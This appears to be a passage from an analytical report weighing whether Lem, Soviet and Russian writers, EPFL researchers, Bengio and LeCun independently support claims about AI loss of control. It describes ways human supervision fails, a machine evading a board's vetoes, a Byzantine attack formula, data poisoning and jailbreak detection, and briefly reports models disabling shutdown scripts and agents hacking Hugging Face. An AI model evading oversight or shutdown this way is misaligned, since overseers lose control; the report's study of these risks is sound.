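A 2023 Ipsos poll in 31 countries found that nervousness about AI products was highest in English-speaking countries and among the lowest in Japan. But people can be relaxed about a translation app and still think superintelligence would be dangerous. The poll also does not show that religion or cartoons explain the difference between countries. Yamakawa has suggested several other reasons why Japan discusses existential risk so little, including the language barrier, reluctance to contradict superiors and a lack of awareness that AGI is feasible.

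### Japanese and Western parts of the argument

Yamakawa and his colleagues had their own reason to believe AGI was feasible: machine learning programs already did some of the work of particular brain regions. The language models that have since come closest to AGI are not modelled on the brain's structure, so they support the group's belief that AGI was feasible more than they support its method. Yamakawa was also aiming for coexistence between humans and AI before Japan had an organised alignment community, but that aim is a hope about the outcome and doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

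He now argues that people will lose control because of instrumental convergence, an idea his papers take from Bostrom and other Western writers. The papers add little to the case for it. Takahashi's ecosystem scenario is the main exception, because it could be right even if instrumental convergence is wrong.

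## Stanisław Lem in Poland and AI risk writing in Russia

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), best known for the science fiction novel *Solaris*, anticipated Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, in which people cannot switch off machines they depend on. His 1964 non-fiction book about the future of technology includes a chapter on machines that first help to run a society and end up governing it. There was no AI safety movement for Lem to learn from. In Russia, by contrast, the best-documented writing on AI risk began with translations of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

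### Machines that govern

In the English translation, *Summa Technologiae* (Lem, 2013), the argument runs from page 93 to page 111 and resumes on page 144. It begins with the "intelligence amplifier", a device proposed by the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, which would multiply intelligence as a crane multiplies a worker's strength. Lem imagines one with an IQ of 10,000. Engineers who write a machine's program also set the limits of its intelligence, but Lem argues that they may not need to write one. People can jump over a ditch without knowing the mathematics of jumping, and evolution produced brains without a plan. Engineers might likewise obtain a "black box", a device that works although nobody knows how, and judge it only by its results.

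Lem's first example is a steel mill run by a black box, an idea he took from the British management theorist Stafford Beer (pages 101–103). If a manager has to approve every decision that affects people, the mill no longer regulates itself. Without that approval, it may do its job so well that it bankrupts all its competitors and ruins the country's economy. Programming it to obey labour law might protect its own workers but lead it to do more harm to rival firms. Lem adds that a mill run without regard for workers or competitors would produce steel more efficiently, which gives owners a reason to choose the more dangerous machine.

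He then imagines a larger black box that runs a whole economy and tries to keep living standards high (pages 103–107). It calculates that the population is growing too fast and proposes adding a contraceptive to the drinking water. A board of human advisers, which has the power to block such proposals, vetoes it. Lem expects that after a few vetoes the machine would find less direct methods.

In his example, a medicine against tooth decay causes one genetic mutation and a medicine against baldness causes another. Neither mutation alone harms fertility, but together they reduce it. The machine detects only that births fall as more people take the tooth medicine, and reports this to the board. The board tests the tooth medicine on animals, which have not been given the baldness medicine, and finds no effect on fertility. The machine then encourages people to take the tooth medicine. It has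 no information about genes, so it has not hidden anything from the board. Lem writes that a century later every sixth child might have a short tail, or people might have become less intelligent because intelligent people are harder to regulate. AI researchers now use "specification gaming" for a similar problem, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way its makers did not want.

On pages 144–153, Lem explains why human supervision might fail. A very capable machine could produce theories too long for anyone to keep in mind, and any version short enough to understand would leave out too much. Its controllers would therefore need other machines to help them check it. If the machines agreed, the controllers would only be carrying information from one to the other. If they disagreed, the controllers might as well toss a coin. Lem considers a law against machines too complex for people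 to check, but dismisses it as fiction because a growing economy would need them. People could keep the final decision for ever, but whenever they overruled the machine they would find that its advice had been better, and after several painful lessons they would stop overruling it.

### What Lem did and did not claim

| Claim in today's debate | Lem's view in *Summa Technologiae* | Pages |
|---|---|---|
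| Machines could become more intelligent than people | Probably yes | 93–96, 144–146 |
| Nobody may understand how they work | Yes | 96–99 |
| They could do harm while pursuing the goal people gave them | Yes | 102–107 |
| People may be unable to supervise them | Yes | 146–149 |
| Their abilities will grow explosively | He describes a gradual spread driven by economic need | 149–152 |
| They will seek power | No, though they may find ways around a veto | 105, 152 |
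| They could wipe out humanity | He expects dependence, perhaps a comfortable one | 152–153 |
| Action is urgent | He gives no date, but wants decisions to stay in human hands | 111 |

Lem therefore gives much more support to the claim that AI may be hard to control than to the claim that losing control would be catastrophic. He calls the revolt of thinking machines an old satanic myth in new clothes (page 92). His argument doesn't require a conscious machine, which makes it closer to Bostrom's than to Zhao Tingyang's or Zhou Zhihua's. He also assumed that nobody intended to replace people with machines throughout civilisation (page 91), an assumption that is doubtful now that companies are trying to build AGI.

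His fiction covers some of what he left out. In "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), a mathematician builds an artificial intelligence and realises that it could make humanity obsolete. *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, consists mainly of lectures by a superintelligent computer. The Pentagon builds it for military strategy, but it loses interest and lectures people on their modest place in evolution instead. It resembles Zhao's superintelligence more than Bostrom's in this respect, but a story is not evidence for either view because its author decides what the machine does.

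### Wiener and Ashby as a shared ancestor

Lem learned about cybernetics very early. From 1948 to 1950 he attended Mieczysław Choynowski's seminar for junior academics at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski 2019) reports that he read Wiener's books there and learned English from them. He may also have learned from Polish cyberneticians after 1950, but according to *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* (2025) almost nobody has studied those contacts.

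*Summa Technologiae* credits Ashby with the amplifier and cites a chapter in the second edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* on the unpredictable effects of such machines. Wiener recalls in that edition that he had already warned of social dangers from automatic machines in the first. Western AI safety also drew on cybernetics. Russell often quotes Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes, and I. J. Good belonged to the same London dining club as Ashby. Lem is therefore independent of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell, but he shares a source with them.

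It is less certain that all of Lem's argument came before Good's 1965 paper. Lem dated the conclusion of the translated text August 1966, two years after the first edition. On page 150 he mentions a power failure that had stopped lifts and subway trains in Manhattan "a few years ago". If he meant the blackout of November 1965, he wrote at least part of the passage on supervision after Good's paper. The passage on the economic machine looks older, since it treats President Kennedy's defeats in Congress as current events. Either way, there is little sign of borrowing, because Lem's machines gain power through society's need for them, whereas Good's gain it by designing better machines.

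Lem's agreement adds more when less of the Western experts' shared error comes from cybernetics. In the earlier example, ten Western experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 have an effective number of 1.82. Suppose cybernetics accounts for 0.1 of that correlation and the later AI safety literature for 0.4. Lem shares only the cybernetics, so his errors correlate with theirs at 0.1, and adding him raises the effective number to 2.50. If the shares are reversed, his errors correlate with theirs at 0.4, and adding him raises it only to 1.92. These shares are invented, and the real ones probably differ from claim to claim. Lem relied on Ashby for the idea that an amplifier was feasible and on Wiener for the general danger of unforeseen results, but his detailed account of how supervision would fail appears to be largely his own.

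Communist Poland may have been another source of Lem's concern. He lived under a planned economy and may have seen how a central authority can pursue its targets at people's expense. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) examines how Lem had already used the terms of cybernetics to write about society in his *Dialogues* of 1957. He set his cautionary examples in capitalist countries, perhaps because that was safer for a Polish author.

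### Soviet scientists who expected thinking machines

Not all of Wiener's readers became worried, and Lem later said that *Dialogues* reflected "almost limitless cognitive optimism". In the Soviet Union, *Cybernetics* conflicted with official philosophy, so libraries kept it in closed collections. Pospelov (1998), in *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*, explains that military researchers therefore led the early development of the field. A Russian edition of *Cybernetics* came out in 1958. Soviet cyberneticians also built on earlier Soviet work in mathematics and physiology, according to *Soviet scientific programme on AI*, so not all of their ideas came from Wiener.

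On 6 April 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician, gave a lecture in Moscow titled "Automata and Life". In a letter that year to Aksel Berg, the admiral and engineer who headed the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, Kolmogorov proposed that a system should count as thinking if people could sensibly discuss science or literature with it. He argued that artificial thinking beings were possible in principle by that definition, but added that progress was much more modest than popular articles suggested.

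A popular account of the lecture appears in Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis's collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (1968). The account discusses whether machines could reproduce and evolve until they were much better than the originals, which is close to Good's idea. It also covers the objection that machines can never think because, as Gödel showed, formal systems leave some questions unanswered. Kolmogorov replied that people cannot answer every question either.

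These texts support the claim that machines as intelligent as people are feasible, but they contain no warning about such machines. Kolmogorov wanted to reassure people that explaining human creativity would not make its achievements less valuable. He also told Berg that his own ideas did not seem new and that many Soviet colleagues shared them. Berg did not share them. He wrote in 1962 that machines "do not think and never will", and in the foreword to the 1968 collection he and his fellow editors said that machines do only what people have designed them to do.

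The disagreement makes both Kolmogorov's belief and Lem's worry somewhat better evidence, because reading Wiener evidently did not lead everyone to the same conclusion. The 1968 collection also included a short piece by Lem called "Myths of Science", probably the section of *Summa Technologiae* with almost the same title, in which he says that machines will not revolt. If so, Soviet readers of the collection saw his most reassuring writing on the subject.

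### Alexey Turchin's translations and catalogues

AI risk writing in post-Soviet Russia has a much clearer Western source. Alexey Turchin, who studied at Moscow State University, translated essays by Yudkowsky and Bostrom into Russian from the 2000s onwards. The *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit concerned with technological disasters, credits him with all the Russian translations on the foundation's site. They include Yudkowsky's essays on AI as a global risk and on the biases that distort people's judgment of such risks, and Bostrom's paper on how humanity might become extinct.

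Turchin found an existing audience in the Russian Transhumanist Movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. He dates its founding to about 2003 in *avturchin's Shortform*, his notes on the online forum LessWrong, and he joined in 2007, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin*. The translations gave this community a new subject, and the same small circle later took up other Western ideas. Igor Kiriluk, one of the movement's four founders, organised Moscow's first meeting on effective altruism in about 2013.

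Turchin also wrote his own book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, on how humanity might die out in the twenty-first century. His later *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, written with David Denkenberger, sorts AI disasters by when they might happen: before an AI starts to improve itself, while it is gaining power, or after it has taken over. It covers only disasters that would end civilisation or kill everyone, and leaves out unemployment and accidents with self-driving cars. It builds mostly on Western work, including that of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* likewise starts from proposals such as Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" and Bostrom's "singleton", a single authority at the highest level.

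A catalogue like Turchin's can still contain new ideas, but one of its more unusual scenarios is similar to the plot of the 1961 British television serial *A for Andromeda*. In Turchin's scenario, extraterrestrials send a radio message promising great benefits to anyone who runs the computer code it contains. A long list also isn't evidence that any item on it is likely, because someone who sets out to collect every possible catastrophe will include many improbable ones.

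Two parts of Turchin's thinking are more Russian. The first draws on Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century philosopher who believed humanity had a duty to use science to resurrect the dead. Turchin hopes that simulations of the past could do this. Fedorov's ideas may give him a further reason to want humanity to survive, but they do not show that AI threatens it. The second is an argument about Russia itself. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2019* (2019), Turchin called the country prone to technological disasters because it combined advanced technology with poor management, a high tolerance for risk and a desire to catch up militarily with the West and China. This argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's account of machine goals. It suggests that someone might build a dangerous system carelessly, but it applies equally to reactors and aeroplanes.

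### What a forgotten precedent is worth

Few AI researchers could read Lem's *Summa Technologiae* before its English translation came out in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence*. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles attributes much of the delay to Lem, who doubted that American translators were capable of translating it. Nautilus's essay about the book is titled *The Book No One Read*. The *Summa Technologiae* page on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, suggests that an earlier translation might have made his vocabulary standard, so that people would now say "intelectronics" instead of "artificial intelligence".

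Language cannot be the whole explanation, because Wiener and Good wrote in English and most AI researchers paid little attention to their warnings for decades. The computers of the 1960s were too weak to make the danger seem close. Lem also gave engineers little to work on. He included no equations, and he advised keeping machines out of government rather than looking for ways to make them safe there.

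The neglect of Lem's work makes it more useful as evidence of independent agreement. If Bostrom and Russell had grown up reading *Summa Technologiae*, its influence could explain why current accounts of supervision resemble Lem's. They apparently did not, so the resemblance suggests that people who think carefully about powerful machines tend to notice the same problem, though it doesn't show that they are right about it.

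Precedents also look more impressive in hindsight because many people wrote about the future in the 1960s, and readers today search their books for whatever came true. Lem's admirers point out that he foresaw virtual reality and search engines, but a fair test would include his failed predictions too.

At least one of Lem's premises, that people would come to rely on black boxes, has since held up. In 1964 engineers generally understood the machines they built, and computing could have stayed that way. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which even their makers cannot fully explain. Lem's view that machines would have no desire for power is harder to assess. The models that, according to TC260, disabled their own shutdown scripts did so to finish a task. That is closer to Lem's economic machine working around its board's vetoes than to a revolt.

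## French-speaking researchers

Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, came to AI risk by asking how to trust a result when many computers work together and some send false data. Their question is related to Lem's, which was how people could check a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow. Yoshua Bengio, who was born in Paris and works in Montreal, helped invent the methods behind today's AI. He knew the Western arguments about loss of control for years but began to act on them only in 2023.

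### Computers that send false data

A large AI model takes too long to train on one computer, so engineers divide the data among many machines, called workers. Each worker calculates how the model's parameters should change, and a central server averages the results. Some workers may be faulty or controlled by a hacker. Computer scientists call such machines Byzantine, after a thought experiment about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

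Averaging gives no protection against even one such machine. Suppose there are n workers, the honest answers for some parameter add up to S, and a hacker who controls the last worker wants the average to be u. The hacker only has to send

x = nu − S

If nine honest workers send 1 and the hacker wants an average of −5, he has the tenth worker send −59. The median would still be 1, so the attack would fail if the server used the median. But real models have a huge number of parameters, and taking the median of each one separately can produce a combination that no honest worker sent. In 2017 El Mhamdi and three colleagues published a rule for this case, which roughly picks an answer close to most of the others. A year later he and two co-authors showed that an attacker could get around such rules by staying close to the honest answers on most parameters and pushing one far off. Researchers are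 still refining the 2017 approach, for example in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

A recommendation algorithm such as YouTube's has a similar weakness, because it learns from what users watch and upload, and some users are fake accounts. This worry doesn't come from Bostrom, but El Mhamdi already knew some Western AI safety research. He published a second paper at the same 2017 conference, on how people could interrupt a group of learning machines without teaching them to avoid interruption. It built on 2016 work by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute. Because both of El Mhamdi's papers appeared at the same conference, their dates don't show which influence came first.

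### *Le fabuleux chantier*

In their book *Le fabuleux chantier* ("the fabulous endeavour"), launched in November 2019, Hoang and El Mhamdi argue that AI safety is urgent because of algorithms people already use. According to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, about 70% of the videos people watch on YouTube come from its recommendations. An algorithm with that much influence can spread hate speech and fake news even if nobody intends it to, and attackers can manipulate it. The 70% figure shows how much people rely on recommendations, but not how much harm the recommendations do. Someone who clicks on a suggested video might have searched for something similar anyway.

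El Mhamdi told EPFL that people worry about AI that nobody can switch off, while millions already cannot turn off their phones because apps have learned to hold their attention. This is loss of control only in a weak sense, since the phone does not resist being turned off. But it resembles Lem's prediction that people would keep the power to overrule a machine but stop using that power. His concern also doesn't depend on AGI or on a machine with plans of its own, so El Mhamdi could be right even if Bostrom is wrong.

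The book's stated aim, in its subtitle, is to make AI *robustement bénéfique* ("robustly beneficial"). "Robust" is a common term in El Mhamdi's field and appears in the title of his doctoral thesis, but "beneficial" is not a common term there. The phrase very probably comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, whose Chinese translator had translated "robust" as "powerful". The first sentence of Hoang's *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (2018) cites the research priorities published with that letter. The book also borrows Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline".

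Hoang's roadmap divides alignment among five imaginary characters. Erin collects data, Dave works out what the world is probably like, Charlie judges how desirable that is, Bob turns the judgment into rewards, and Alice acts to earn them. Much of this is Western. Charlie should go by what people would want if they were better informed and thought more carefully, an idea from a 2004 essay by Yudkowsky. All 89 of the roadmap's references are in English, and four are to work by Nate Soares of MIRI. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which Hoang and El Mhamdi wrote with others at EPFL, covers instrumental convergence and Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about a near-perfect predictor that Yudkowsky's circle has long discussed and that has no obvious use in fixing YouTube.

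The distributed-computing parts are more original. Hoang wants many copies of each character, so that a few corrupted Bobs cannot change Alice's rewards much. He points out that new Bobs might behave well until there are enough of them to take over. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but anyone who designs an open network has to consider newcomers who do this. Hoang also observes that an algorithm making billions of decisions a day will make thousands of mistakes even if it is right 99.9999% of the time. Andrew Yao later raised much the same worry about missing guarantees.

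Hoang, El Mhamdi and a colleague also produced a mathematical result about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone tries to maximise it. If the gap between the measure and the true goal is occasionally enormous, pushing the measure high enough makes it move against the goal. This result supports the claim that AI may be hard to control, regardless of who first raised the question. El Mhamdi has since worked on poisoning the training data of language models to plant hidden triggers. Hoang and El Mhamdi also consider superintelligence a major issue, according to Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), but most of their evidence concerns unreliable data and badly chosen goals in ordinary systems.

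### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that the subject had interested him for about a decade. He read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument but carried on with his work, because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and would bring great benefits long before it became dangerous.

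When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two its command of language impressed him, and he changed his mind over the winter and spring. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives several reasons:

| What moved him | Claim it bears on | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 used language well and appeared to reason | AGI is feasible, perhaps soon | Systems that every researcher could try |
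| His own new training method might close the remaining gap in reasoning | AGI is feasible, perhaps soon | His laboratory |
| Computers can share what they learn far faster than people | Superintelligence would follow AGI | A talk by Geoffrey Hinton |
| Nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable | AI may be hard to control | Reading about AI safety |
| He feared for his 20-month-old grandson | Action is urgent | His family |

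Bengio had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked some ingredients of deliberate reasoning. GPT-4 was also evidence against that view, because it reasoned better than its predecessors, probably without any fundamental change in design. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Hinton thought that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass people because machines can communicate much faster. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while an ordinary gigabit network connection carries about 25 million times as much. Many copies of an AI system could therefore study different data and quickly pool what they had learned.

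Bengio would love his grandson just as much if AI were harmless, so by Goldman's condition, his love is not evidence of danger. He later told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he wanted his children to have a future and that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable. That is a view about how much risk to accept, and someone who thought disaster very unlikely could share it, so it is not evidence of danger either. But his family may have made him examine an argument he had been avoiding. He describes his earlier self as "somehow looking the other way", and admits that his thinking is probably still biased.

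### Whether his conversion checks the argument

Bengio knew Russell's argument for years without accepting its practical conclusion, so he evidently does not believe whatever he reads. He had set the argument aside because AGI seemed remote, not because he had found a flaw in it, and ChatGPT mainly changed his estimate of when AGI would arrive. His change of mind is therefore fairly good evidence that AGI is feasible and may come soon. It is weaker evidence that such a system would escape control, because he had largely granted that part of the argument in 2019.

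Yoshua Bengio's later reading is a better check on whether AI can be controlled. He knows neural networks as well as anyone, and in his FAQ he went through the objections because he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". The conclusion was also painful, because it meant that his life's work might have done harm. He therefore had both the skill and the motive to find an easy answer to the control problem, if there was one. However, he had already signed the public call for a pause in March 2023, which would have made changing his mind again embarrassing.

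Bengio's opinion is also linked to those of other concerned experts. He used Russell's and Hinton's arguments, saw the same new models they did, and has since helped organise joint statements with Chinese scientists. By November 2026 he was warning of "huge dangers", and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) described him as the most cited scientist alive. Many people hear his warning because he is famous, but it is still one expert's opinion.

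### LeCun's dissent

Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. LeCun, a Frenchman, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs a company called AMI Labs. He saw the same advances as the other two but, unlike them, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

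LeCun has long rejected the argument that an intelligent machine would want to take over. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador attributed the human drive to dominate to evolution, which machines have not gone through. This is a good reply to films about robot revolts but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument from instrumental convergence does not require a drive to dominate.

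LeCun made a different argument in Seoul in October 2026, as Park Ji-eun reported for the South Korean site iNews24. He said that AI improves gradually and in many areas, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He thought that developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft, given suitable safety standards. He added that present AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge outside mathematics and software. Software is an important exception because a system that writes and breaks software well could help improve itself or escape a test environment. Gradual progress would give people time to correct mistakes, but Takahashi and Lem both described how people could lose control gradually.

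In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had designed its isolated test environments badly. This explanation does not count against the Western argument, because Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that cause harm by doing what people asked. LeCun may still be right that better engineering would have prevented the incident.

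LeCun and Bengio both have interests at stake, though this doesn't show that either is wrong. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on an alternative to language models, and he says that talk of extinction is bad for the industry. Bengio has become a leading voice on AI safety, so he has a reputation to protect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three prizewinners had a 40% chance of becoming worried if the danger was real and a 20% chance if it was not. If Hinton and Bengio became worried independently, the odds of danger would be multiplied by four. LeCun's lack of worry would multiply them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, for a combined factor of three. If Bengio had just followed Hinton, the combined factor would be only 1.5. LeCun's dissent is weaker evidence against the danger than Hinton's worry is for it, because under these assumptions most experts would remain unworried whether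 or not the danger was real.

### Why native language is a poor measure

In this report, Bengio counts as a Western expert even though his first language is French. Like LeCun, who is also a native French speaker, he made his career in North America, published in English, and worked at Bell Labs in New Jersey.

Counting Bengio as a foreign expert because he was born in Paris would make his agreement look more than 40 times as valuable as it is. In the earlier example, adding one largely independent foreign expert to ten Western ones raised the effective number by 0.68, while adding an eleventh Western expert would raise it by only about 0.015.

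The language of a text is no better a guide to where its ideas come from. RAS-NSA (2026), a Canadian research network on security, lists *perte de contrôle* ("loss of control") first among the gravest risks of AI in a paper written in French, but takes its categories from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Scepticism in French can be imported too. The newspaper Libération printed an interview in which Michael I. Jordan, an American who now works in Paris, called superintelligence a science-fiction term (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan supervised Bengio when Bengio was a young researcher at MIT.

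Some French scepticism is about companies' motives. *L'IA hors de sa boîte* (Pajot, 2026), a briefing for the French international relations institute Ifri, examines the strategies behind American companies' sudden calls for a pause and regulation, including the possibility that they want rules that suit them. That possibility is a reason to discount what the companies say, but it does not show whether AI can escape control.

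### France's safety institute and CeSIA

The French government has shown little public interest in the problem of controlling AI. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (January 2024) recommended a French evaluation centre modelled on the British, American and Singaporean institutes. A year later the government launched INESIA, a partnership of four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and one of the four, says INESIA's aims are national security and public trust. The minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, said that it would help people to "use AI in confidence", according to Indiplomacy. The announcement did not mention the problem of control, which had inspired the first institutes of this kind.

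*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government dossier by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, cites a French critic of machines, the Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos. He condemned obedience and irresponsibility in his 1940s book *La France contre les robots*. His fear that people obey too readily differs from Bostrom's fear of machines that do not obey.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which started in Paris in 2024, is a more active advocate of concern about loss of control. French usually distinguishes *sécurité* (safety) from *sûreté* (security), but translators do not always follow this distinction. CeSIA translates the *sécurité* in its name as "safety", while LNE translates the same word in INESIA's name as "security".

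According to the funding website Manifund, CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French student group. Open Philanthropy gave EffiSciences $9,600 to encourage students to study existential risks, and Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences — Existential Risk Programs (2023)* lists another $205,000 from Open Philanthropy in July 2023. CeSIA's own funders include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which have close ties to effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also helped pay for AI Impacts' surveys. CeSIA published an opinion piece with Bengio on red lines for AI and invited him and Russell to speak in Paris, so the three are not separate sources when they give French readers the same warning.

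CeSIA also teaches AI safety at two leading French universities and advises popular YouTubers, one of whose videos on the subject passed three million views in a month. As these arguments spread, the views of young French researchers will become weaker evidence of independent agreement. But CeSIA has also produced some new measurements by testing programs meant to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Every program did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks, with detection rates as low as about a third. This result concerns misuse by people more than machines escaping control, but the test could have shown that the programs worked.
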